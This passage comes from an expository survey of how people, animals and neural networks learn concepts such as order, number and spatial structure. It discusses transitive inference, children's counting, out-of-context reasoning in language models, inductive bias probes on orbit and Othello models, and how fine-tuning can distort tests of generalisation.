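In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026), Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues found that a least-squares classifier of this kind reproduces the main features of transitive inference in people and animals. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* shows that even a single model neuron can learn the ranks, with its output for an item being the item's rank. Training presents pairs of items and specifies which one ranks lower. If the neuron's outputs for a pair do not differ by at least a set margin in the right direction, its weights shift by a small multiple of the difference between the two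 inputs.

The linear learner should also find some pairs easier than others. The values of A and E differ by 4 and those of B and D by only 2, so random noise will reverse the choice between B and D more often. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect and find it in many species. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys learning nine-item lists were nearly perfect on pairs such as B and H after one session but still made many errors on neighbouring items. This would be odd if they were deducing their answers from neighbouring pairs, since B against H would then require six premises and B against C only one.

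The linear learner does not explain everything that monkeys do. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (2017), Jensen, Alkan and colleagues gave people and monkeys a block of trials with only F and G, the last two items of a seven-item list, before teaching them the full list. Choosing F earned a reward every time, so a learner that only tallied rewards should have overvalued it and had trouble with the rest of the list, but the monkeys had no such trouble.

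After that block, the linear learner would value F at 0.5, G at −0.5 and unfamiliar items at 0. It would therefore prefer F to E until training on that pair corrected this. The people, who were new to the task, briefly showed the same bias towards F. But the monkeys, which had done many sessions with different lists, learned to expect that unfamiliar items would rank above F. A learner that only stores a value for each item cannot carry that expectation from one list to the next, so the monkeys had learned something more general about the task.

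Members of the same species may also differ. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* concludes that an associative model alone cannot explain the choices of some of the hens tested. This does not show that those hens reasoned logically, because they may have learned ranks.

### How much a learner memorises

A real network can also learn a separate response to each pair, which would let it get every taught pair right and still have no preference between B and D. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, explained when a learner that can do both will generalise. For the learners they studied, the answer depends largely on one number, the conjunctivity factor:

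α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d) / (κₛ − κ_d)

Each κ measures how similar the network's internal states are for two pairs of items. The pairs are identical for κₛ, share one item in the same position for κₒ, and have no item in the same position for κ_d. If sharing one item raises their similarity half as much as being identical does, α is 0, and the network can only add up contributions from separate items. If sharing an item doesn't raise it at all, α is 1, and the network is a lookup table of pairs. In a typical network with one hidden layer, α is about 0.15.

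The network's bias towards small weights determines how much it relies on item values and how much on memorised responses. A value for B helps with both A–B and B–C, while a memorised response to A–B helps only with that pair. Using item values for part of the task therefore allows smaller weights, even when memorising alone would be enough. For five items and no other penalty on the weights, the theory gives the following outputs, where a positive number means that the learner chooses the first item.

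| Pair | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C (taught) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D (new) | 2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| A–C (new) | 2 | 1.08 | 0 |
| A–E (new) | 4 | 2.16 | 0 |

The middle column most resembles results from people and animals. The learner's preference is stronger for A–C than for B–D, although both pairs are two steps apart. People and animals also tend to do better on pairs that include an end item. The B–D output is slightly weaker than the output for a taught pair, and some experiments also find an advantage for taught pairs.

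The theory does not imply that every network will pass. Lippl and colleagues found that networks which substantially reorganised their internal representations during training generalised poorly, although such learning helps on many other tasks. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, trained networks on the neighbouring pairs of a seven-item list. All 100 of their simple linear classifiers and all 100 of their small feedforward networks generalised to the other pairs. They also trained recurrent networks, which have a form of memory, to compare items shown one after the other. Every recurrent network learned all the taught pairs, but the number that generalised ranged from 65 to 200 out of 200, depending on which connections could change and how tightly the training constrained them.

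Networks of the same design can pass or fail a test of transitive inference depending on whether they store the pairs in their weights or read them from the input. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), Geerts, Liu and colleagues trained some small transformers on one fixed order of seven items, which the networks stored in their weights. These networks chose correctly between items they had never compared and showed a distance effect. Other transformers saw a new order in every problem, with the neighbouring pairs listed in the input, and were trained to answer a question about one of those pairs. They learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. On untaught pairs, they did better than chance only if the pair included an end item, which they could recognise because it appeared with only one other item. If the test had included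 only pairs with an end item, these networks might have seemed to understand the order.

The copying networks had the capacity for transitive inference, since networks of the same design learned it when their training included distant pairs. Others passed after training only on linear regression, in which they had to work out a linear rule from examples and saw no ordered lists. Their success is a clear case of transfer, but they evidently transferred an inductive bias toward linear solutions, which suits ordered lists. It would be a stretch to call this bias a concept of order.

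### Lists with an exception

Some relations are only mostly transitive. Suppose that in a sports league A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and so on down to G, but E usually beats C. C, D and E then form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. A learner could still reasonably expect B to beat F, but no ranking can fit all the results.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extended the theory to such lists. Their learner treats new pairs and taught pairs differently:

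new pair: output = rⱼ − rₖ
taught pair: output = m × y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ)

Here rⱼ and rₖ are the learned ranks of the two items, y is the correct answer (1 or −1), and m is the share of the answer that comes from memory. When α is above 0 and there is no penalty on large weights, m is 1, so the learner gets every taught pair right, including the exception.

With α at 0.15, the seven ranks from A to G are 1.01, 0.37, −0.15, 0, 0.15, −0.37 and −1.01. The order is reversed inside the loop, with E above D and D above C. The learner still prefers B to F by 0.74, but the gap would be wider without the exception. The distortion grows if the learner relies more on memorised pairs, if a penalty keeps its weights small, or if there are more items on either side of the loop. The learner can then rank the last item before the loop below the first item after it. A learner working only from ranks never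 makes this kind of systematic error on an ordinary list.

Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned four small language models on results between sports teams and between poker hands. The models did well on ordinary lists. When a list contained an exception, they were usually right about pairs on the same side of the loop but much less consistent about pairs on opposite sides, where some models were wrong more than half the time. These errors are good evidence that the models had learned something like ranks, which their success on ordinary lists could not have shown. A person who reasoned explicitly about the league would probably treat C, D and E as a special case, but Cheng and Lippl did not test people.

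Even learners that have no exceptions to deal with can succeed at the same task and still differ. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes networks that learned how to learn ordered lists, each arriving at one of two strategies. Both strategies worked for transitive inference, but only one let networks link two separate lists after learning how the end of one related to the start of the other. People and macaques can also link lists this way.

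### Opposite patterns of error

People can deduce an order from premises, so the question for them is when they do. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that deduction and reading answers from stored ranks should produce opposite patterns of error. Items further apart in the order should be easier to compare for a learner that uses stored ranks, because the ranks differ more, but harder for one that works through the premises, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong.

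The table shows this with invented figures. In the first method, the ranks are one unit apart and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second method gets each step right 95% of the time and succeeds only if every step is right.

| Distance between items | Reading off ranks | Step-by-step deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 74% |

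B and D are two steps apart, and the methods do about equally well at that distance. A correct choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence about which method produced it. The change in accuracy from near to distant pairs is much better evidence.

Russin and colleagues taught 40 adults an order of seven images over 100 trials with feedback, by telling them which objects some aliens preferred. One test used these familiar images and hid the clues behind grey boxes. The other used unfamiliar images and showed the clues needed to work out the order. With familiar images, people were more accurate on pairs further apart in the order, but with unfamiliar images they were less accurate and slower on such pairs.

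People had clues to search through in only one of the two tests, and searching might itself have made distant pairs slower and harder. A second experiment largely avoids this problem, because everyone read eight statements, in scrambled order, that ranked nine animals by weight. The statements matched the animals' real weights for 49 people and followed a shuffled ranking for the other 50. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second. People seem to have relied on what they already knew when it agreed with the statements, and worked through the statements when it did not.

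Small transformers showed the same two patterns, but Russin and colleagues had trained them to write out reasoning steps for new orders and then fine-tuned them on one fixed order, which makes the result less surprising. The language models are better evidence because nobody had trained them for this experiment. They answered questions about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about new ones, such as 11 people by height, with the neighbouring pairs listed. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orders and fell for new ones. All 18 were open models with at most 70 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

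The researchers then disrupted each method separately in the small transformers and in one language model, Qwen3-32B. To disrupt stored ranks, they erased the direction in each network's internal activity that encoded an item's rank. To disrupt deduction, they disabled the attention heads that attended most to the relevant premises during reasoning. Attention heads are the components that pass information between parts of the input.

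Erasing the rank direction made both kinds of network worse on familiar orders but left their step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling the attention heads (only 32 of 4,096 in Qwen3-32B) did the reverse. Together with the error patterns, these results are strong evidence that the networks have two partly separate ways to pass the same test.

The evidence for a similar division in the brain is weaker. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not complete inferences when the premises came in scrambled order. In a 2006 experiment, some people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning an ordered list. They did better on new pairs than people who had not taken it. Russin and colleagues got a similar result by disabling the attention heads while their transformers learned a list. But the drug study had 11 people in each group, and its result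 was only moderately significant (p = 0.03).

So far, only humans are known to do worse on pairs that are further apart in the order, so the animal experiments show no sign of step-by-step deduction. This is only weak evidence that animals cannot deduce, because they usually learn one fixed order over many trials, and people also rely on ranks under those conditions. To find out, researchers would have to give animals new premises and test them before they could learn the ranks.

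Reading off ranks may still count as using a concept of a particular order. The macaques in the nine-item study could carry a learned order from one task to another, which suggests that they could use their representation of it for more than one purpose. But knowing where seven pictures rank is far from understanding transitivity. Someone who understands transitivity also knows when not to apply it. For example, if Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carla's, Ann is not Carla's mother. Choosing B over D cannot test this knowledge, and even a reliable step-by-step reasoner could lack it and treat every relation as transitive.

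### Learning what number words mean

Counting is another skill that children can perform before they understand it. A child of two or three may recite "one, two, three, four, five, six" and point to a toy with each word, yet hand over a random handful when someone asks for four. The child has not grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted.

Researchers test children's understanding of number words by asking them to give a puppet a certain number of toys. *Early number word learning* describes a version in which the experimenter first asks for one toy car, then asks for one more after each success and one fewer after each failure, and stops once the child has given five. A child who can reliably give two cars but not three is called a "two-knower". A child who gives five correctly at least two times out of three is classified as a cardinal-principle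 knower.

Children spend about a year learning the first three or four number words one at a time. Then, at around three and a half, they seem to work out all the rest at once. Le Corre and Carey (2007) explain that children could do this by discovering a rule about counting. If one number word refers to n things, the next word in the list refers to n + 1. A child who discovers this rule would not have to learn "seven" and "eight" separately.

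Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a program-induction model of this leap. Their learner hears number words in the presence of sets of objects and searches for a short program that takes a set and returns the right word. The programs can test whether a set has one, two or three members, remove an object from a set, move along the memorised list of number words, and call themselves. The model scores each program by how well it predicts the words and how simple it is:

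P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

A two-knower's program might be: if there is one object, say "one"; if there are two, say "two"; otherwise, don't give a number. This is simple and already correct for small sets. Extending it takes another instruction for each new word. The alternative is a program that calls itself:

count(S) = "one" if S has one member; otherwise, the word after count(S with one member removed)

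For three ducks, the program removes one duck and starts to count the remaining two. It then removes another, which leaves one duck, so it returns "one". It moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, and reaches "three". This program is more complex than the two-knower's, but it covers every word in the list. The learner switches to it when there is enough data to justify the extra complexity, and gains all the remaining number words together, so gradually accumulating evidence can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

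Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield had argued that such learning must presuppose the knowledge it is supposed to explain. A child who knows only the first few number words could just as well conclude that the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. To reach the right rule, the child would already need something equivalent to the natural numbers. In *Do children learn the integers by induction?* (2008), they concluded that children could not get from "one, two, three" to the whole sequence by simple induction.

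Piantadosi and colleagues replied that their learner can represent systems that start again, and learns them when the data support them. It normally learns the ordinary system. Their reply is a good answer to the charge of circularity. But the learner starts with a lot, including the ability to recognise sets of three and to write programs that call themselves. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that children probably have such abilities by the time they learn number words. The model shows only that children could learn to count in this way.

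### Children who pass and still get numbers wrong

*Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) reports tests of 84 children classified as cardinal-principle knowers. Many did not know which of two numbers in their own count list was greater, or that each number is one more than the last. They were most reliable with small numbers such as 5 and much less reliable with numbers such as 25, even if they could count past 30. Children who could count higher and were better at estimating the size of a set did better on these questions.

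If the children had worked out one rule for the whole list of number words, they should have been able to apply it to 25 almost as well as to 5. Davidson and colleagues therefore found little evidence that passing the test involves a general discovery about number words. The pattern suggests that children first learn to carry out the counting procedure, then learn what follows from it one number at a time. Asking a child for five toys cannot show this, because the child can pass by counting out toys until reaching "five" and handing them over.

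The results don't rule out the program-induction model, because its program only determines how many objects are in a set. Running it on six ducks gives "six", but it contains no instruction for comparing "six" with "five" when there are no ducks to count. To see that six is always one more than five, a child would have to reason about how the program works on any set, so a child could have the whole program and still fail Davidson and colleagues' questions. The results do count against Piantadosi and colleagues' broader description of the leap as one that gives children a rich system of interrelated numerical concepts.

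One could also reply that the children understood the rule but failed because the questions about large numbers were harder in other ways. Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel made a broader argument of this kind in 1978. They proposed that children know the principles of counting before they learn the number words, and that these principles guide the learning, as Le Corre explains in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*. On that view, even a child who fails to give four toys when asked may know the cardinal principle. To support this view, researchers would need a version of the task on which such children succeed.

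Elizabeth Spelke raises a different problem with tests based on number words. Some researchers judge whether children have the concepts of the natural numbers by whether they know that each word in the count list stands for one more than the last. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, objects that this begs the question of whether children learn those concepts. Children obviously learn number words, so defining the concepts by mastery of the words assumes that children learn the concepts too. Her objection also limits what we can conclude from the children who did not know how "twenty-four" and "twenty-five" are related, since they may have lacked knowledge of the words and not of the numbers.

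## Training on one task and testing on others

Nobody can list everything a child has heard about numbers before a counting test, but experimenters have more control over what a neural network is taught. They can train it on one task, keep other tasks out of the training data, and then test it on those other tasks.

### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on one task and tested it on others. GPT-3.5 is an early OpenAI language model that much stronger ones have since replaced. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, narrower dataset) using only distances and compass directions between cities. Afterwards, they asked it what City 50337 was really called, which country it was in and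 what people ate there.

A single training example isn't enough to identify the city, because a city 11,800 km from Santiago could be anywhere on a large circle. Only the distances from several known cities together identify it as Paris. Treutlein and colleagues call it inductive out-of-context reasoning when a model infers a hidden fact from evidence scattered across its training data and later uses that fact without any of the evidence in the prompt.

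The researchers compared each coded city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that the model could not copy the answers for a nearby city. Questions about distance and direction, in five phrasings each, gave 5,000 examples per coded city. Comparisons among the coded cities added 45 more per city, for a total of 25,225 examples. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model could not match it to a figure memorised from the web.

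The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of the model, each with different codes. On the taught task, the models' estimates of distances to cities they had not practised were off by 283 km on average. The models gave a coded city's real name 56% of the time. When they picked a local dish from five, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

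A model might answer "Paris" whenever someone asks about a mysterious city, so these scores need baselines. For open questions, Treutlein and colleagues shuffled the codes and measured how often the model gave the same answer about a random coded city. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which code belonged to which, would score about 20% on both the test and this baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning. Even then, the model might have favoured the right answer because it was the most famous option. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

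The model was told in every prompt, in training and in testing, that a company had encoded real cities and that the model had access to their real names. This made the test easier, because the model had to work out which city a code stood for, but not that the code stood for a city.

The models were less accurate about distances under 2,000 km, including the distance from a coded city to the real city it stood for, which is zero. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training. That is plausible, but a person who knew that City 50337 was Paris could easily say how far it was from Paris.

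### Functions known only by their outputs

In the same study, researchers taught GPT-3.5 a set of 19 simple functions under random six-letter names. Each basic example gave a function's output for one input between −99 and 98. If "rkadzu" subtracts 1, an example might show that rkadzu(−75) is −76. The researchers then asked the model to define the functions, invert them and combine them.

The model wrote correct definitions for most of the simplest functions but did poorly on ones like 3x + 2, which both multiply and add. Results could differ greatly between similar functions. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it seems to have learned that the function added a small number without being able to state which.

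The model's training had always gone from a function's input to its output, but it still did better than the baseline at inverting functions, which meant naming an input that would produce a given output. Earlier research found that language models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that functions are different because the model already knew how to undo operations such as subtraction.

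Combining functions was the only test the model had practised for. About half of the 96,000 training examples combined functions from a group of eight by applying one to another's output, adding or subtracting their outputs, or adding or subtracting a whole number. The test used other functions, which the model had practised only singly. The model beat the baselines by just 6% when applying one function to another's output and by 20% when adding or subtracting outputs. This is weak evidence of a concept that combines freely with others, especially as the model had practised the same operations on the group of eight.

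### A new concept or a new name?

The model's knowledge of French food came from its original training, because the fine-tuning data did not mention food. Fine-tuning only had to link the code to Paris, so on this reading the model learned a new name for a concept it already had.

The choice of cities supports this reading. Treutlein and colleagues used only famous cities in the main experiment because GPT-3.5 had trouble with less famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when they included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. If the model had built up a representation of each city from the distances, a less famous city should have been about as easy to identify as a famous one.

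The functions are harder to explain as new names for old concepts. In a further experiment, the model could define functions with large constants, such as x + 883. It probably didn't already have a concept of adding 883, but it did have concepts of addition and the number 883. Someone who thinks concepts are structured symbols could reasonably say that the model had combined them into a new concept.

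Treutlein and colleagues also tried a task with no names. Each training example applied one of two hidden functions to three numbers, and the model later had to identify both functions from a list of five. It did poorly, though better than the baseline. A name is therefore not essential, but this task was also harder in other ways, so the result does not show how much a name helps.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In one version, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to the activity of one layer wherever a code name appeared. This worked at least as well as changing the weights. They propose that the original model already represented the concept and that the vector steers its activity towards that representation.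 Since only the vector was trained, the model must already have had everything else it needed to answer the untaught questions. This is strong evidence that it had learned a name.

Several different internal states can apparently make the model treat a code as London. The obvious vector to add is the difference between the model's activity for "London" and its activity for the code. That vector also worked in the early layers, but the learned vectors pointed in very different directions from it and from each other.

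Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) used a similar restriction to teach relations in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*. They added new words to two small language models and trained only the vectors for those words. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B learned that the first of ten items was smaller than the second, the second smaller than the third, and so on. It then correctly answered at least 97% of questions about items further apart. But it was right only 1% of the time when the items were in the wrong order. Every statement in its training had been true, so it accepted almost anything.

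When the training included false statements, the model was right 61% of the time for items two steps apart and 90% of the time for items nine steps apart. The new words' vectors, averaged over ten runs, formed a pattern like the one for ordinary numbers, so the model may have fitted the words into an ordering it already had. A simple tally of which items came first in the false statements could also explain why accuracy rose with distance, since large items came first in most of them and small items in few.

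In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, giving it only code names and answers, never coordinates. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught the model about them mainly through one task at a time. After learning their distances from other cities, the model could use the new cities only in questions about distance, whereas learning about angles improved its answers on all the tasks. New names cannot explain this difference, because the invented cities had new names in both cases.

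Distances contain enough information to locate a city, but the model seems to have stored them in a form it could not use for the other tasks. GPT-3.5 did not have this problem with Paris, perhaps because it already had a concept of Paris that it could use in many tasks. The two models are too different for the comparison to establish this.

### The inductive bias probe

Park's and Treutlein's tests have right answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed the inductive bias probe, which instead measures how a model guesses when the right answer is not yet determined.

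The experimenter begins with a hypothesis about the hidden state behind the data, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. A model that organises its input by that state should also generalise by state when it learns something new from a few examples. The experimenter therefore gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on a small set of labelled inputs and records its guesses about other inputs. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two measures:

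R-IB = P(same guess | same state)
D-IB = 1 − P(same guess | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model respects state by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states.

Suppose a lamp is initially off and each button press switches it between on and off. It has two states, on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. A learner sees the labels for one press (on) and six presses (off), then guesses the labels for two, three, four and five. There are four equally likely ways to label the two states.

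| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by whether the lamp is on | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always guesses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the label of the example closest in length | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first learner always gives three and five presses the same label. It gives three and four presses different labels only when "on" and "off" have different labels, which is half the time, so even this ideal learner has a D-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The second learner also gives the same label to inputs that lead to the same state, but only because it ignores its input, so the probe needs both measures.

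### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. Between a planet and the sun, its strength is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

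They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in unfamiliar systems with an R² (the share of variation explained by the predictions) above 0.9999. They then applied a version of the probe for continuous quantities, fine-tuning the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the system's state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model's predictions did not follow the state, and were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

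They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Even when it was trained on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions found a different formula in each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state and copied the most similar cases, so the data and the search were good enough.

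Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model used piecemeal rules instead of one universal law. The strange formulas are only weak evidence for that conclusion, because a search may also return a different strange formula each time if the predictions are merely inaccurate. The formulas are better evidence that the model had not learned to predict Newton's force.

In a smaller test, three leading language models from mid-2025 received the positions along an orbit and 10 of its 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were poor. Their training text must have included Newton's law many times, so they had very probably learned the law and failed to apply it.

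### What predicting moves requires

Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on two problems with a finite number of states. In the lattice problem, a walker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions, and the state is the walker's position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and the state is the whole board. The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. The networks' top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time in Othello and always legal on the lattice.

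The table compares two of the networks, a transformer and an older recurrent design called an LSTM, with untrained versions that started the probe from random weights.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
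| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning the lattice clearly helped the LSTM to generalise by position. But learning Othello made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

The training task may explain this. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and telling them apart doesn't help a network that only has to predict legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different moves. All five networks showed this pattern on both problems. The networks seem to have learned something closer to which moves are legal than to what is on the board.

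Ordinary transfer tests give more favourable results. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs, a task that depends on the board and not on the legal moves. The transformer was right 75% of the time without training on Othello moves and 96% with it. They report that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but training on Othello moves improved the transformer's accuracy without improving its probe scores. The probe used only 100 examples at a time, so it measured how the network generalised from little data. A network may contain information about the board and still not use it when examples are so few.

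### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit model's failure to learn Newton's law partly to how it received numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, as if it were a separate word. These vectors were random at first, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

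Liu and colleagues tested how well it had done so by fitting a linear read-out from the trained vectors to the true coordinates. R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the force depends on distance, a model with a poor map of space will have trouble calculating it. In a simpler experiment with one-dimensional waves, they found that the map's error followed

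1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2, so finer bins need more than proportionally more data.

The figure of 0.86 may understate what the orbit model had learned. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers presumably used better spatial information than the read-out recovered. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a read-out's accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a representation is linear.

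Liu and colleagues then gave new transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. When these models predicted many steps ahead, small errors accumulated and some of the predicted planets fell into the sun. Adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, but the models still did not represent forces precisely. How precisely they represented forces depended on the context length, the number of past positions the model could use. The table gives the R² of linear read-outs for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

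| Past positions | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws help to explain the difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − (GM/r²)(Δt)² × u

where M is the sun's mass and u is an arrow of length 1 from the sun towards the planet. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A model that sees only two positions has too little of the orbit to fit a curve to it, so it needs something like the last term. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. This also gave more accurate predictions, so the model that was better at the taught task had the less Newtonian representation.

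The result is good evidence that the training set-up determines which of two adequate representations a transformer forms. It does not show that the short-context model would pass the test the earlier model failed, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning on forces. Their data were also simpler. The sun's mass never changed and the planet's mass played no part, so the models could not learn how force depends on mass. By limiting the model to two positions, the researchers also built in part of Newton's theory, that only the immediate past matters.

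Learners that act can also succeed without an accurate model of their surroundings. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn an internal model of a simple physical system, such as a pole on a moving cart, to control it. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards even though their models became inaccurate within a few steps. When the researchers made one type of agent plan with its model alone, its reward fell sharply on two of the three systems, because other parts of the agent had been making up for the bad model.

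### What a failure after fine-tuning shows

Vafa and colleagues inferred from the fine-tuned model's failure that the original model had not learned Newtonian mechanics. But fine-tuning changes a model, and the changed model may fail to use what the original had learned. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained added weights in every layer of Gemma, the model answered hardly any of the untaught questions about cities and functions, probably because it had overfitted. When they changed the model less, it answered many more. Anyone who had tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that the model could not make these inferences.

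Luck in the original training matters too. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on the seven city tasks, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. All the models did about equally well on the training tasks. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each one on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

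Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. The models that failed did as well as the successful ones on the kind of question they had practised. A researcher who had trained just one model would probably have seen it fail and might have blamed the data or the design. Vafa and colleagues' orbital results come from one main model and a variant trained on simpler systems, so the same kind of luck could have affected them.

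Yang and Park also measured how much a good representation would have helped. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the model's internal activity throughout training, and accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. With the coordinates shuffled among the cities, it stayed at 17%. A model with an accurate, usable map therefore nearly always passed, so failure on this test is good evidence that a model lacked one. In the orbital study, the method given the true state similarly shows that a learner which generalised by masses and distances would have found Newton's law, so the model's failure is good evidence that it did not generalise that way. The failure is weaker evidence that the model contained no information about those quantities.

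The models that failed had learned to answer the practised questions by changing their representations during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park penalised such changes, models with poor representations could no longer learn even the practised questions well. Accuracy on those questions now ranged from 10% to 86%, and models that did better on them also tended to do better on the mixed test. Restricted fine-tuning is a better test of what the original model had learned, because it can add little that the model lacked. Wang and colleagues' single vector and Shaki and colleagues' new words are stricter versions of the same method.

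Yang and Park also copied a successful model's internal representation into two unsuccessful models by training their activity to match its activity. This raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 28% and 27%. Training one model to imitate another's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%, even though their outputs became more alike. Copying representations also improved generalisation in two small language models, so the effect is not limited to artificial maps.

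Fine-tuning can also fail because it comes too late. In another experiment, the original training never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Yang and Park later fine-tuned them on exactly the missing relations, but none of 25 runs did well on the mixed test. Copying the representation of a model trained on both groups together did join the maps, which shows that the network could hold a single map even though fine-tuning had not produced one.

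## Many tests of one concept in language models

Researchers generated the training data for the city and orbit models themselves, but outsiders seldom know exactly what a large language model was trained on. Its developers rarely publish the enormous collection of text they first train it on, and they describe only in outline the problems they use for further training. A task is untaught only if neither stage included it, so the first step of the argument, that the learner had no training on task B, is often little more than a guess.

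Researchers call it contamination when test material ends up in the training data. A contaminated model may have seen the exact questions and recall the answers. It may also have practised many questions of the same type, so the test differs from its training much less than the designers intended.

One precaution against memorisation is to use recent material. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of the poems in their study of definitions from competitions held after the models' training data ended. The models could not have memorised those poems, though their training data surely included many explanations of what a sonnet is.

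Another response is to test the same concept in many ways. Memorising an answer about sonnets is little help in repairing a faulty sonnet, and a shortcut that solves one puzzle about symmetry may well fail on a very different one. Each new kind of test is another chance to rule out a rival explanation, unless the training data covered the variations too.

### ARC and ConceptARC

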